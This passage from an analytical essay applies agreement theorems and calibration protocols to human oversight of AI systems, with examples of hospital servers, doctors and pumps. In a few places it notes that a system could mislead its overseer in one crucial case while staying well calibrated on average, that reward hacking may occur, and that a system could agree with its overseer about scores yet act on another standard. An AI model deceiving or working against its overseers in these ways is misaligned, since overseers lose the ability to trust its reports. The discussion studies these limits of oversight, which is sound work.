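The full theorem does not need exact common knowledge, and it allows for wannabes who also make mistakes about whether they disagree. They must nearly agree that both are "self-respecting", meaning that each estimates its own average error to be close to zero in situations like this one. They must also nearly agree that one of them is "savvy", meaning that its estimates of the two average errors are consistent with the size of the disagreement.

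Self-respect is a reasonable condition, but it concerns an agent's beliefs about itself, which may be false. A system could be well calibrated over a thousand plans and still be overconfident about the fifty that its overseer questions. It should correct those fifty estimates if it has noticed the overconfidence, but it still counts as self-respecting if it hasn't. More seriously, the average error is taken over a set of states that a limited agent may be unable to describe, in which case the agent might have no opinion about that average.

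This argument also depends on the common prior. If the system and the overseer have different priors, their ideal estimates average to two different values of P(safe | R). The 25-point difference could then come entirely from the priors, with no error on either side.

Aaronson objects that Hanson does not provide a protocol. Even if two wannabes agreed about every matter that does not depend on the state, the theorem would not show how they could reach agreement about the plan. But they can use it to decide where to look, which is in the hospital's records, if it has them, of earlier plans to which the system gave about 95% and the overseer about 70%. The share of those plans that turned out to be safe is an estimate of P(safe | R), provided that the shared prior is realistic. If 80% were safe, the system's estimates were 15 points too high on average and the overseer's 10 points too low.

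Using records in this way also exposes a weakness in the claim that disagreements are not about information. An ideal reasoner could calculate the average error without any records, just as it could calculate π without measuring a coin. A limited reasoner may have no better way to estimate it than to look at past cases. If the overseer has watched the system misjudge a dozen old servers and the system doesn't remember them, the overseer has information about the system's average error that the system would need to be told.

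## Agreement between people and AI systems without a common prior

A hospital that has recorded its AI system's past estimates can use them to correct the next one, even if nobody knows the system's prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, builds an agreement theorem on this idea. The theorem requires both parties' statements to match what later happens, instead of assuming a common prior. Aran Nayebi keeps the Bayesian agents of the earlier theorems but lets them start from different priors.

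### A doctor and a predictive model

Suppose a doctor and a predictive model see one patient a day and estimate the probability that the patient has an infection. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has met. The doctor notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. So even if the model is more accurate on average, the doctor should sometimes overrule it. Each day goes as follows:

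1. The model states a probability based on its data about the patient.
2. The doctor examines the patient, considers the model's number and states her own.
3. If the two numbers are within ε of each other, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model replies with a new number, the doctor replies to that, and so on until a reply is within ε of the statement before it.
4. Both learn whether the patient had an infection.

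Ordinary calibration would require that, of all the patients the doctor rates at 60%, 60% have an infection. *Conversation calibration* requires this separately for each round and for each number that the other party has just stated. If the model says 30% for some patients, and the doctor replies 60% for a few of them, then 60% of those few must have an infection. In symbols, for every round k in which the doctor speaks and every pair of numbers v′ and v,

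Σ (v − yₜ) = 0.

The sum covers the days t on which the conversation reached round k, the model had just output v′ and the doctor replied v. The outcome yₜ is 1 if that day's patient had an infection and 0 otherwise. The model must meet the same condition in its own rounds. In practice the condition can hold only approximately, so the paper allows small errors and treats nearby values of v′ as the same.

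Conversation calibration is much weaker than the calibration of a Bayesian with a correct prior, who would be calibrated given everything said so far. It involves only the last two statements, so an algorithm can achieve it efficiently. Neither party needs to know the other's prior or what the other could have observed.

If a person and an AI system are both conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough run of days their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. This is the same as Aaronson's bound for Bayesians with a common prior.

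We can see why from the patients whom the model rated at 30% and the doctor at 60%. Since 60% of them had an infection, the average squared errors are

- for the model, 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33;
- for the doctor, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The difference is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between their numbers. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous statement by more than ε reduces the average squared error by more than ε². If this happens in a round on at least a share δ of all days, that round lowers the average over all days by at least δε². The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

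This proof tracks the average squared error of the predictions against real outcomes, whereas Aaronson's tracks the average square of the estimates themselves. Because the error shrinks as the model and the doctor talk, the proof also shows that their final predictions are, on average, more accurate than the first predictions of either.

The paper gives a way to make any existing model conversation-calibrated without changing its first prediction. An algorithm keeps a separate record of outcomes for each later round and each range in which the doctor's latest estimate might fall, and it chooses replies that fit that record. If only half of the patients whom the doctor rates at 60% have an infection, the model learns to reply 50%.

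These replies do not use the patient's data again, so they may add little to the doctor's estimate. Suppose the doctor is already well calibrated and the mix of patients is stable. In the records, about 60% of the patients she rates at 60% will have an infection, so the model will soon learn to repeat roughly her latest estimate. They will agree in the third round, but only the doctor will have combined the model's data with the examination. The model will have contributed its first estimate and a check on her past errors. A more sophisticated model could contribute more, and the theorem would also apply to it.

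The algorithm may also need many patients. To guarantee agreement within twice the ideal number of rounds, it needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is a billion days, or about 14 trillion with the constants in the proof. The proof allows for outcomes that arrive in the most misleading order possible, so ordinary patients should require far fewer. Two Bayesians with the same correct prior would need only one conversation, but that assumes a common prior, which we wanted to avoid.

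### Exchanging only recommendations

Few doctors would state a thousand probabilities about one patient. In another version of the protocol, the doctor and the model exchange only their recommended actions. This version requires a utility function, available to the model, that gives each combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. The exchange ends when, by each party's own assessment, the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than their own.

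Calibration now imposes one condition for each pair of actions. On the days when the model has just recommended the first action and the doctor replies with the second, the probabilities behind her reply must be right on average. The number of conditions therefore depends on the number of action pairs, not on how finely anyone states a probability.

They now need at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in our example instead of 1,000. Each round that leaves at least a share δ of conversations unfinished raises the average utility by at least εδ, and utility cannot exceed 1. The bound contains ε instead of ε² because utility rises in proportion to the disagreement, while squared error falls with its square. The two round counts are not exactly comparable, because a gap of 0.1 in utility is not the same as a gap of 0.1 in probability.

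Agreement about an action can also hide a large disagreement about the facts. Suppose these are the utilities:

| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |

Treatment is better whenever the probability of infection is above 1/3. If the model's probability is 50% and the doctor's is 90%, both recommend treatment and the conversation ends at once. That is fine if treatment is the only decision. But a colleague who later decides whether to move the patient to intensive care should not assume that the two agreed on the probability of infection.

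### Which oversight tasks qualify

The protocol suits tasks with a long series of cases whose outcomes soon become known. Predicting whether a software change will fail its tests is a good example, because developers can run the tests regardless of the prediction.

The old server fits the protocol less well, because the protocol assumes that both parties learn the outcome of every case. If the overseer rejects a plan to switch the server off, nobody finds out whether the plan was safe. A system could therefore be well calibrated on the plans the hospital approved but badly wrong about the ones it rejected. The hospital could address this by testing a random sample of rejected plans on a copy of its network. It is harder to see what would count as an outcome when the question is whether an AI system has a hidden goal, and for questions about human extinction there is no series of cases to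 learn from.

Even where outcomes are available, the guarantee may not protect against rare dangers, because it concerns averages. If one plan in 200 is dangerous and δ is 0.1, every dangerous plan could fall among the 10% of cases that the guarantee does not cover. The overseer and the system might also agree on every dangerous plan and be wrong each time, with little effect on their average error. A system that gave honest estimates in 10,000 routine cases and a misleading one in a single crucial case would still look well calibrated.

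*Tractable Agreement Protocols* contains no experiments, so it does not show whether doctors or overseers would meet the condition it places on them. In the laboratory, participants discounted what they had to infer from other people's actions, which suggests that many would not. A doctor who gives too little weight to the model's estimates will be systematically wrong in the cases where the two disagree.

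Part of the guarantee still holds if only the model is calibrated. The proof compares each statement with the one before it, so the model's replies are still at least as accurate on average as the statements they answer, apart from small errors. The doctor might keep saying 70% and the model 50% for as long as they talk. But someone who cares more about accuracy than agreement could stop the conversation and use the model's last reply.

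When an overseer consults several systems, the overseer and each system must be calibrated towards each other, but the systems need not be calibrated towards one another. With n parties, the limit is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, which is 6,000 for an overseer and two systems in our example.

### Many objectives and many agents

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) presents a framework called ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement, in which N agents, some human and some AI, exchange estimates about M objectives. The framework does not rely on repeated cases or known outcomes. Each objective j has a set of possible states and a function fⱼ that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. One function might score how safe a plan is and another how helpful. D is the number of states in the largest of these sets. Each agent has its own prior for each objective, and the agents'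 information partitions are common knowledge.

The agents succeed if, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

P( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects at the end of the conversation. Nayebi's main theorem is that rational agents achieve this for all the objectives, with an overall failure probability of δ, after a number of messages of the order of

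MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one objective and two agents, this is of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²).

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts bear on whether a plan is safe, so that D is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. Leaving constants aside, the first term is about a hundred times larger, and it is the price of starting from different priors. (The second term exceeds Aaronson's 1,000 because Nayebi derives it from a result for many agents.)

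Either agent could describe everything it had observed in twenty bits, so a million messages is a lot. If the two descriptions together identify the state, both agents can look up its score, and their priors no longer matter. If not, the agents may still disagree, but exchanging a million estimates would not help either, because estimates cannot reveal more than the observations they are based on.

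### From different priors to a common one

In a June 2026 talk of the same title, Nayebi summarised the algorithm behind the theorem. For each objective, the agents exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They then condition on that prior and continue until they agree.

Swapping priors is harmless once beliefs are compatible, though a Bayesian might be expected to refuse. Suppose there are three states, which Alice groups as {1, 2} and {3}, and Bob groups as {1} and {2, 3}.

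| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's prior | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob's prior | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Constructed prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When Alice cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart, she considers state 1 twice as likely as state 2. When Bob cannot tell states 2 and 3 apart, he considers state 3 three times as likely as state 2. The constructed prior has both ratios. Neither Alice nor Bob ever held this prior, but it would have led to exactly their current posteriors. Ruling out further states does not change the ratios between those that remain, so they can adopt it without changing any present or future estimate.

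Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet identified when a common prior exists regardless of the agents' posteriors. For two agents, if the chains that define common knowledge connect all the states, a common prior exists when the agents' total number of groups is one more than the number of states. The example meets this condition, with four groups and three states. Nayebi uses the same condition in his proof. Each time a message lets an agent divide a group in two, the total number of groups rises by one, so a limited number of divisions is enough to meet the condition.

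However, the proof also assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some message will soon divide a group. This is true when the agents share a prior, but can fail when they don't. In the earlier example, the overseer and the system had both read the same quiet log, and put the probability that the server was still needed at 27% and 3%. There are two states, needed and not needed, and neither party has private evidence. Each would therefore state the same number in both states, so their statements rule out neither. No common prior could give both 27% and 3% from the same evidence, so the algorithm never finds one, and the two repeat their numbers forever.

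The first version of Nayebi's paper argues that a disagreeing agent would find the other's message highly improbable, and that this surprise would divide a group. The overseer might well be surprised to hear 3%, but would learn only about the system's prior, not about the server.

The agreement theorem cannot hold for every set of rational agents with different priors. It would hold if the agents had enough private evidence and revealed enough of it in their messages, in which case the evidence would have made their priors compatible. They could also settle on a compromise prior, such as 15%. Bayes' rule gives the overseer no reason to accept a compromise, though Hanson's argument about the origins of priors might.

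### How hard agreement has to be

Nayebi also proves lower bounds meant to show that alignment is difficult even for perfectly rational, cooperative agents. In these bounds, ν is the distance between the agents' priors, which Nayebi does not halve.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that leave the agents' posteriors closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
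| Protocols that first construct a common prior, with a limit on how much evidence each bit carries | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Nayebi concludes from the first bound that encoding all human values is intractable, and repeats the conclusion in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post summarising this work for alignment researchers. But the bound is only a few bits for one objective and two agents, and it grows in proportion to the number of objectives. It becomes prohibitive if that number is astronomical, for example if every possible state has its own objective.

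The proof in the first version also uses unrelated objectives, so progress on one never helps with another. People's values are probably more connected. For example, a doctor who learns how much a patient minds pain can guess what the patient will think of several treatments.

The factor N² is also doubtful, at least as derived in the first version. In that proof, each agent holds a number and all of them have to estimate the total. Any two agents need to exchange a couple of bits, and Nayebi sums this over all pairs. For 100 agents, with ε and δ both 0.1, the sum is about 10,700 bits. But one message can serve many pairs. If 99 of the agents each send their number to the hundredth in ten bits, and the hundredth sends each of them the total in another ten, all 100 will be within 0.1 of each other after 1,980 bits. The published proposition claims only that some functions require this much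 communication, so a different example might support it.

The bound that includes D applies only to protocols that begin by constructing a common prior. It is the most alarming bound because D can be enormous. That is a good reason to avoid those protocols where possible, but it does not show that reaching agreement by other means is subject to the same bound.

Nayebi then considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate by sampling and exchange noisy messages. The theorem's upper bound on the time they need to agree is exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and want only an even chance of agreeing to within 50 percentage points, the published version's bound on sampling and evaluation steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits, up from about 26 billion digits in the first version. Both numbers are upper bounds for one method, and the increase comes from a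 change in the proof, not a discovery about how hard it is to agree.

This method also has a lower bound. If two agents' priors differ by ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they can start talking, and ν can be as small as e^(−D). This is because random sampling will almost never hit a very rare state. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable when there are many states.

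That inference does not always hold. Two agents whose priors differ by ν expect scores that differ by at most ν, so if ν is tiny, they agree almost perfectly before seeing any evidence. The difference in priors matters only if later evidence points to the rare state, as it did for the two network monitors once the alarm went off.

Nayebi's practical advice is easier to accept than the theorems behind it. Nayebi recommends aligning each AI system on a small set of objectives suited to its task, such as coding, and concentrating testing on the situations where safety is most at stake. An overseer who has time to examine only a hundred situations should not choose them all at random.

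Nayebi anticipates the objection that neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians, and replies that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it will be no easier for real ones. This reasoning about lower bounds is sound if safe oversight requires agreement on every expected score, but oversight often requires less. For example, a hospital could let its AI system act freely on reversible changes and make it ask permission for the rest, even if they never agreed on how risky each change was.

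### Estimating a score and acting on it

In Nayebi's framework, the functions that score the states are fixed before the conversation starts, and every agent can evaluate them. The first version describes each function as something "the human already internally prefers", which gives the human a reason to cooperate. Nobody has to write the function down, because people can often recognise a good result they could not specify in advance.

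This is a reasonable way to model an AI system that is learning what its overseer wants, but it leaves out whether the system will act on what it has learned. A salesman may know which purchases a customer will regret and sell them anyway. Similarly, a system could agree with its overseer about the expected score of every plan and still choose plans by some other standard. The framework also assumes that everyone is estimating the same function, so it cannot represent a dispute about which function to use.

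Nayebi presents earlier approaches to alignment as special cases of his framework. In the first version, judged debate is the case where two agents must agree exactly, and this requirement replaces the judge. But judged debate is a contest, and it can work even if the debaters never agree, so long as the judge picks the right answer. In Nayebi's framework, no agent gains from another's loss, and we cannot infer from the number of messages needed for agreement whether honest debaters beat dishonest ones.

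*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is a better fit because the person and the robot share a prior and are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. Nayebi treats the reward as the function to estimate, and the messages as statements of how much reward each agent expects. But a solution in the original approach is a joint plan for how both should act, so agreement about expected rewards is only part of it.

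The published version compares the approaches in a table of features, such as whether they need a common prior, and only ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement has every feature. A framework with weaker assumptions than another includes it as a special case only if it also reproduces the other's guarantee. Nayebi writes that ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement can absorb *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, and marks that paper as unable to handle several objectives, but the paper has a version for d quantities at once, with a limit of d/(ε²δ) rounds.

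More importantly, its guarantee depends on outcomes that both parties later observe, and Nayebi's agents never observe any. Such outcomes could help the overseer and the system that are stuck at 27% and 3%. If the hospital has records of a hundred servers with equally quiet logs and can find out how many were still needed, it should be able to tell which estimate is closer.

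## Why agreement is not the same as accuracy

Two people can agree perfectly and still miss something they would have learned by combining their evidence. Yet when two estimates match, an overseer may see no reason to check them against records of past outcomes.

Suppose Alice and Bob each privately toss a fair coin and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. They want to know whether the sum of the two numbers is odd. Each sees only their own number, and whatever it is, the sum is odd with probability 1/2. Both would therefore announce 1/2 however their coins landed, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge, and repeating them would change nothing. Yet if either had said how their coin landed, the other would have known the answer.

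*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus. Alice and Bob agree, but not on the estimate they would hold if they pooled all their evidence. Reaching that estimate is called *information aggregation*. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that neither the consensus of Bayesian agents after several rounds of debate nor a weighted average of their opinions can be more informative than their pooled evidence.

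In the coin example, Alice and Bob know that they are ignorant. Two reviewers could be in the same position and feel confident. Suppose one reviewer reads the program that sends drug doses to a pump, and the other reads the pump's settings. Each part uses either milligrams or micrograms, both units are equally common, and the two parts use the same unit in 98% of installations. Whichever unit each reviewer finds, both will say that the installation is safe with probability 98%, even when it is one of the 2% that get the dose wrong by a factor of a thousand.

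The problem is the same whether the reviewers are people or AI systems, and ten more reviewers of the program would not help. A record of outcomes would not reveal the problem either, because a reviewer who says 98% every time is perfectly calibrated. The reviewers need to tell each other what they saw, or one of them needs to read both parts.

A false consensus can do even more harm in more complicated problems. Bedaywi and colleagues construct problems in which two parties immediately agree on an action they both think is best, yet do very badly. When 20 bits of conversation would be enough for a perfect decision, the action they agree on may have an expected value of only about 0.001, out of a maximum of 1.

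### Evidence that overlaps

Economists call evidence like the two coins *complements*, because each piece is more useful to someone who has the other. Two thermometers in the same room are *substitutes*, because after reading one, you gain less from the other. Agreement is much more trustworthy when the pieces of evidence are substitutes, and there are two main ways to make that precise.

Kong and Schoenebeck count Alice's and Bob's evidence as substitutes if the two are independent given the outcome. Someone who knew whether a plan was safe would then learn nothing about Bob's evidence from seeing Alice's. The pump reviewers' evidence doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who knows that the units don't match can work out one unit from the other.

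When the condition holds, an estimate reveals everything relevant about the evidence behind it. Suppose the prior probability that a plan is safe is 1/2. Alice's evidence raises her estimate to 2/3, so that evidence must be twice as likely if the plan is safe as if it is unsafe. Bob's evidence is three times as likely if the plan is safe. When he hears Alice's estimate, he multiplies the two factors, gets odds of 6 to 1 and says about 86%. Alice adopts his estimate, and both have the probability that their combined evidence supports.

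Kong and Schoenebeck also cover conversations in which people say less than this. They measure evidence by how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome it removes. If, given everything said so far, no participant's private evidence is worth more than ε bits, then the evidence that n participants have failed to pool is worth at most nε bits in total. For example, if five reviewers each have at most 0.01 bits left to contribute, they are missing at most 0.05 bits.

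The proof uses two facts. Pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome are together worth at most the sum of their separate values, and conversation cannot remove that independence. The limit on combined value does not hold for the coins, which are worth zero bits each but one bit together.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, define substitutes by diminishing returns. Write err(A) for the expected squared error of the best estimate based on Alice's evidence, err(B) for Bob's, err(A, B) for both together and err(0) for neither. Their condition is

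err(B) − err(A, B) ≤ err(0) − err(A).

This means that Alice's evidence must be worth no more to someone who has Bob's than to someone who has no evidence. For the coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails. The condition must also hold after anything Alice and Bob might reveal about their evidence, because a conversation could reveal the overlapping part and leave them with a puzzle like the coins. Frongillo and colleagues call this full condition *rectangle substitutes*.

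"Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals" proves that if a quarter of the expected squared gap between Alice's and Bob's estimates is at most ε, then the expected squared distance of each estimate from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence is at most 10ε^(1/3). The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, chosen so that the two estimates almost always fall in the same one. Bob can then guess Alice's interval, and learning it would hardly change his estimate. Because the interval is short, someone who knew only that interval would change their estimate only slightly on learning the rest of Alice's evidence. The substitutes condition says that evidence changes an estimate less, on average, when more is already known, so the rest of her evidence would change Bob's estimate no more than that.

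The bound is loose, since guaranteeing a typical error of no more than 0.1 requires a typical gap of about 0.00006. But it applies to any conversation that produces agreement, and if the evidence violates the condition slightly, the bound worsens only by the size of the violation. It also implies that, with rectangle substitutes, two people who are close enough to agreement cannot later move far apart.

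The measure of error matters when faults are rare. Frongillo and colleagues point out that probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻² for a catastrophe are close in squared error, although one is a hundred million times the other. When faults are rare, tests that look like substitutes can also be complements under squared error. Suppose 1% of plans are faulty, and two independent tests each flag 90% of faulty plans and 9% of sound ones. One flag raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 9%, and a second raises it to 50%. On average, a test reduces squared error more than four times as much for someone who has already seen the other test as for someone who has not. The tests still satisfy Kong and Schoenebeck's condition. Frongillo and colleagues extend their theorem to other measures of error, and the tests count as substitutes under one of these, which is based on information.

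An overseer who rewards reviewers for improving an estimate may discourage them from sharing complements. Kong and Schoenebeck analyse a prediction market that pays each trader for the information they add to the public forecast. Traders do best by revealing substitutes immediately and waiting to reveal complements. With the two coins, the first trader to reveal earns nothing and the second collects the whole payment.

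### What agreement guarantees for any evidence

Whether a conversation pools the evidence also depends on the question. If Alice and Bob had asked how many heads they had tossed, Alice would have said 1.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, and Bob would have known the total at once. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) cites a general result for markets: traders who share a prior are guaranteed to arrive at an asset's true value if and only if the asset is "separable". Roughly, an asset is separable if the traders can never all be stuck at the same estimate while its true value is still in doubt. For example, an asset that pays a dollar per head is separable, unlike one that pays if the number of heads is odd.

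The number of heads is the sum of something Alice knows and something Bob knows. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement does well on questions with this structure even when the pieces of evidence are not substitutes. The paper compares the agreed estimate with the best rule in some limited class, rather than with the best possible use of the pooled evidence. One such class is linear rules, which multiply each observation by a fixed weight and add the results.

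The *weak learning condition* requires that whenever some rule in this class predicts better than a constant guess using the pooled evidence, some rule using only Alice's evidence or only Bob's also beats a constant guess. The improvement from one person's evidence may be much smaller. Linear rules with bounded weights meet the condition because if a sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of its parts must be too. The coin example fails the condition if the class includes products. If we write heads as 1 and tails as −1, the product of the two numbers is −1 exactly when the tosses differ, but neither number alone helps predict whether they do.

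The rest of the argument resembles *boosting*, a machine learning technique that builds an accurate predictor out of rules only slightly better than guessing. Consider the cases in which Alice and Bob both end up at 60%. If a linear rule on their pooled evidence predicted these cases better than a constant 60%, then by the weak learning condition, a rule that uses only Alice's evidence, or only Bob's, would too. But whoever has that evidence would already have used it and would not have said 60%. So no such linear rule exists.

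Two Bayesians who share a correct prior and talk for long enough will therefore predict at least about as well as the best linear rule on their pooled evidence, whatever that prior is. The bound on their excess squared error shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/6), where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for people and AI systems without priors, if they meet a stronger version of conversation calibration. This version requires that, across the cases where one party gives a particular reply to a particular statement, no rule in the class that uses only that party's own evidence would have predicted better.

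An example adapted from *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) shows what the conversation adds. Bob reads the thermometer on a vaccine fridge, and Alice knows the thermometer's error. The fridge's temperature and the error are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees above the usual temperature, Bob should attribute half of that to error and say the fridge is 1 degree above. Alice can double his answer to recover the reading. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, she can subtract 3 and conclude that the fridge is 1 degree below its usual temperature.

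Before she hears from Bob, Alice can say only that the temperature is probably the usual one. If she speaks first and the conversation ends with Bob's reply, her evidence goes unused. Her evidence helps only when combined with Bob's, which violates the substitutes condition. Collina and colleagues' guarantee still applies, because the temperature is the reading minus the error, which is a linear rule.

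The guarantee is weak when its benchmark is weak. When Alice and Bob estimate the probability that the coins' sum is odd, the best linear rule is to say 1/2 every time, and they match it without learning anything. The same is true of the pump reviewers and their 98% estimate. An overseer who suspects a fault that appears only in combination should therefore not rely on an exchange of estimates. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that whenever the weak learning condition holds, some short conversation leads to a nearly optimal decision. Such a conversation can also exist when the condition fails, as in the coin example, where one bit from each person is enough.

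### More than two parties

Suppose Alice has only an imprecise measurement of the thermometer's error, and Carol knows exactly how imprecise it was. Together, the three could still calculate the temperature. But if an overseer asks each of them separately, only Bob's answer will be useful, because Alice and Carol will both say that the temperature is probably the usual one. Averaging the three answers will give a worse estimate than using Bob's alone.

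The order in which Alice, Bob and Carol speak matters, and so does who hears whom. If the temperature and the other two quantities each have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1/2 after Bob gives his estimate. It falls to 1/3 after Alice hears Bob's estimate and gives her own. If Carol hears only Alice's estimate, she can reduce the error to 1/5, but if she also hears Bob's, she can work out the temperature exactly.

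Kearns and colleagues study networks in which each agent fits a linear rule to its own evidence and the predictions it receives, then passes on only its prediction. They show that the error approaches that of the best linear rule as a chain grows, provided that the agents along it repeatedly cover all the evidence between them. If each agent has one piece of evidence and no chain contains more than D agents, the squared error can be at least 1/(D + 1) however many agents there are, even when the pooled evidence would give a perfect answer. This limit applies to the common arrangement in which many reviewers report to one overseer.

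*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a designer could do by choosing the network. If each agent hears from only one other and there are three or more pieces of evidence, no network of finite length is guaranteed to match the best linear rule exactly. If each agent may hear from three others, a network fixed in advance can match that rule for every distribution, using at most 4d² agents for d pieces of evidence, or 400 for ten pieces. Two is also enough, but the construction then needs a very large number of agents. These results assume that every agent knows the relevant correlations exactly. They also concern linear rules, so even the best of these networks could miss a mismatch like the pump's.

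### When everyone shares the same mistake

An estimate can be false even when it pools information perfectly. Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call the pooled estimate "the truth", and Collina and colleagues assume a prior that is both common and correct. Aumann's theorem requires only a common prior, so it does not correct a mistaken prior that Alice and Bob share.

Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems deciding whether a hospital still needs an old server. Both start with a probability of 1/2 that it does. They believe that a needed server has a 1/4 chance of being quiet in any quarter of the year, independently of other quarters, and that an abandoned one is always quiet. The hospital keeps logs only for the first three quarters of each year. Alice has read last year's logs and Bob has read this year's, and all six quarters are quiet.

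In reality, a quarter of needed servers run only at the end of the year, and the rest are active in every quarter. A needed server therefore has a 1/4 chance of being inactive in all six logged quarters, no matter how many logs anyone reads.

| Evidence | Probability that the server is needed, on the shared prior | On a correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Alice's logs or Bob's logs | 1.5% | 20% |
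| Both | 0.02% | 20% |

Under their shared prior, Alice's and Bob's logs are independent given the answer, so the logs are substitutes by Kong and Schoenebeck's definition. Alice says 1.5%, Bob says 0.02%, and Alice agrees. By then they have pooled all their evidence. If the server does the hospital's year-end accounts, they are now almost certain of a false answer. Their pooled estimate is also further from the correct 20% than either of their separate estimates was.

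Sharing exactly what they saw would have solved the pump reviewers' problem, but it does not help Alice and Bob. Checking outcomes would help them, although it did not help with the pump. If the hospital checked a hundred servers that the two systems had rated at 0.02%, it would find that about twenty were still needed. An overseer therefore needs both shared evidence and outcome checks, since each can catch errors that the other misses.

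Copies of one AI model, or models trained on much the same data, probably share many assumptions, including wrong ones. Shared assumptions bring them closer to the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, but also make their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. A third copy that read the same logs would also report 0.02%. An overseer who remembers servers that become active only in December would start from a different prior and object. A single log from last December would probably settle that objection, which the two systems could not do by exchanging more estimates.

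## Whether language models meet the theorem's conditions

The two systems that settled on 0.02% for the old server had priors and posteriors by assumption. Real language models produce text, and Amir Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that agreement theorems therefore do not apply to them. He also argues that two models that give different answers are not disagreeing in Aumann's sense.

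### Pseudo-disagreement

Copies of one model look like ideal candidates for the theorem. They have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, so they seem to share a prior. Each can also read everything the other writes. Konigsberg doubts even this much, because different models can learn from the same data and end up with different weights, and one model may contradict itself when somebody rewords a question. But the main argument goes further:

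1. A posterior is a probability that something is true, whereas a model's output is a sample from a distribution over strings of text. The model may write "the chance of rain is 70%" because those words are a likely continuation, without having assigned 0.7 to rain.
2. Aumann's people differ because they have observed different things. Two copies with the same prompt have observed the same things, so their answers differ only through random sampling. Different models differ because training turned them into different functions, which is not an observation about the case in hand.
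3. Hearing a different posterior from someone who shares your prior rules out some states of the world. Hearing a different answer from another model rules out none, because it is only a fact about that model.

Konigsberg calls this *pseudo-disagreement* and concludes that it carries no evidence about the question.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. The probability that its first answer is right rises to about 84% if a second run gives the same answer, and falls to 50% if the second run gives the opposite answer. So an overseer who sees two runs disagree about whether the server is idle has learned something about the server.

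Konigsberg accepts that divergent answers can reveal a difficult question, and that several runs are more likely than one to include the right answer, but does not regard either as evidence about the world. Konigsberg compares a model whose internal states track the truth to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing it is cold. But a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature, and if two thermometers in the same room differ by ten degrees, nobody should rely on either.

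The argument is partly right, though. Anyone who already knew how often the model gives each answer to this question would learn nothing from one more run. Extra runs help only because nobody knows those frequencies. If the model usually misreads logs like this one, a thousand runs will establish only that it usually says the server is idle. Copies with the same prompt have the same evidence and differ only in how they calculate, like Hanson's two people who value a gold coin using different approximations of π.

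The premise about private information fails when agents have different tools or documents. If one agent has read the access logs and another has tested the backup, each has observed something the other hasn't. The premise is also doubtful for different models, because training may give one model knowledge that another lacks. Medical school changes how a doctor gets from symptoms to a diagnosis, but we would still say that an experienced doctor knows things a colleague doesn't.

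Aumann's proof requires only a number that depends on the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, not beliefs in any rich sense. Researchers can therefore test whether language models meet the first premise.

### Do stated probabilities behave like posteriors?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. In one item, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The study measured the probability the model gave each name before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the probability it gave that sentence after each name. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the names should change by a factor equal to the ratio of the sentence's two probabilities.

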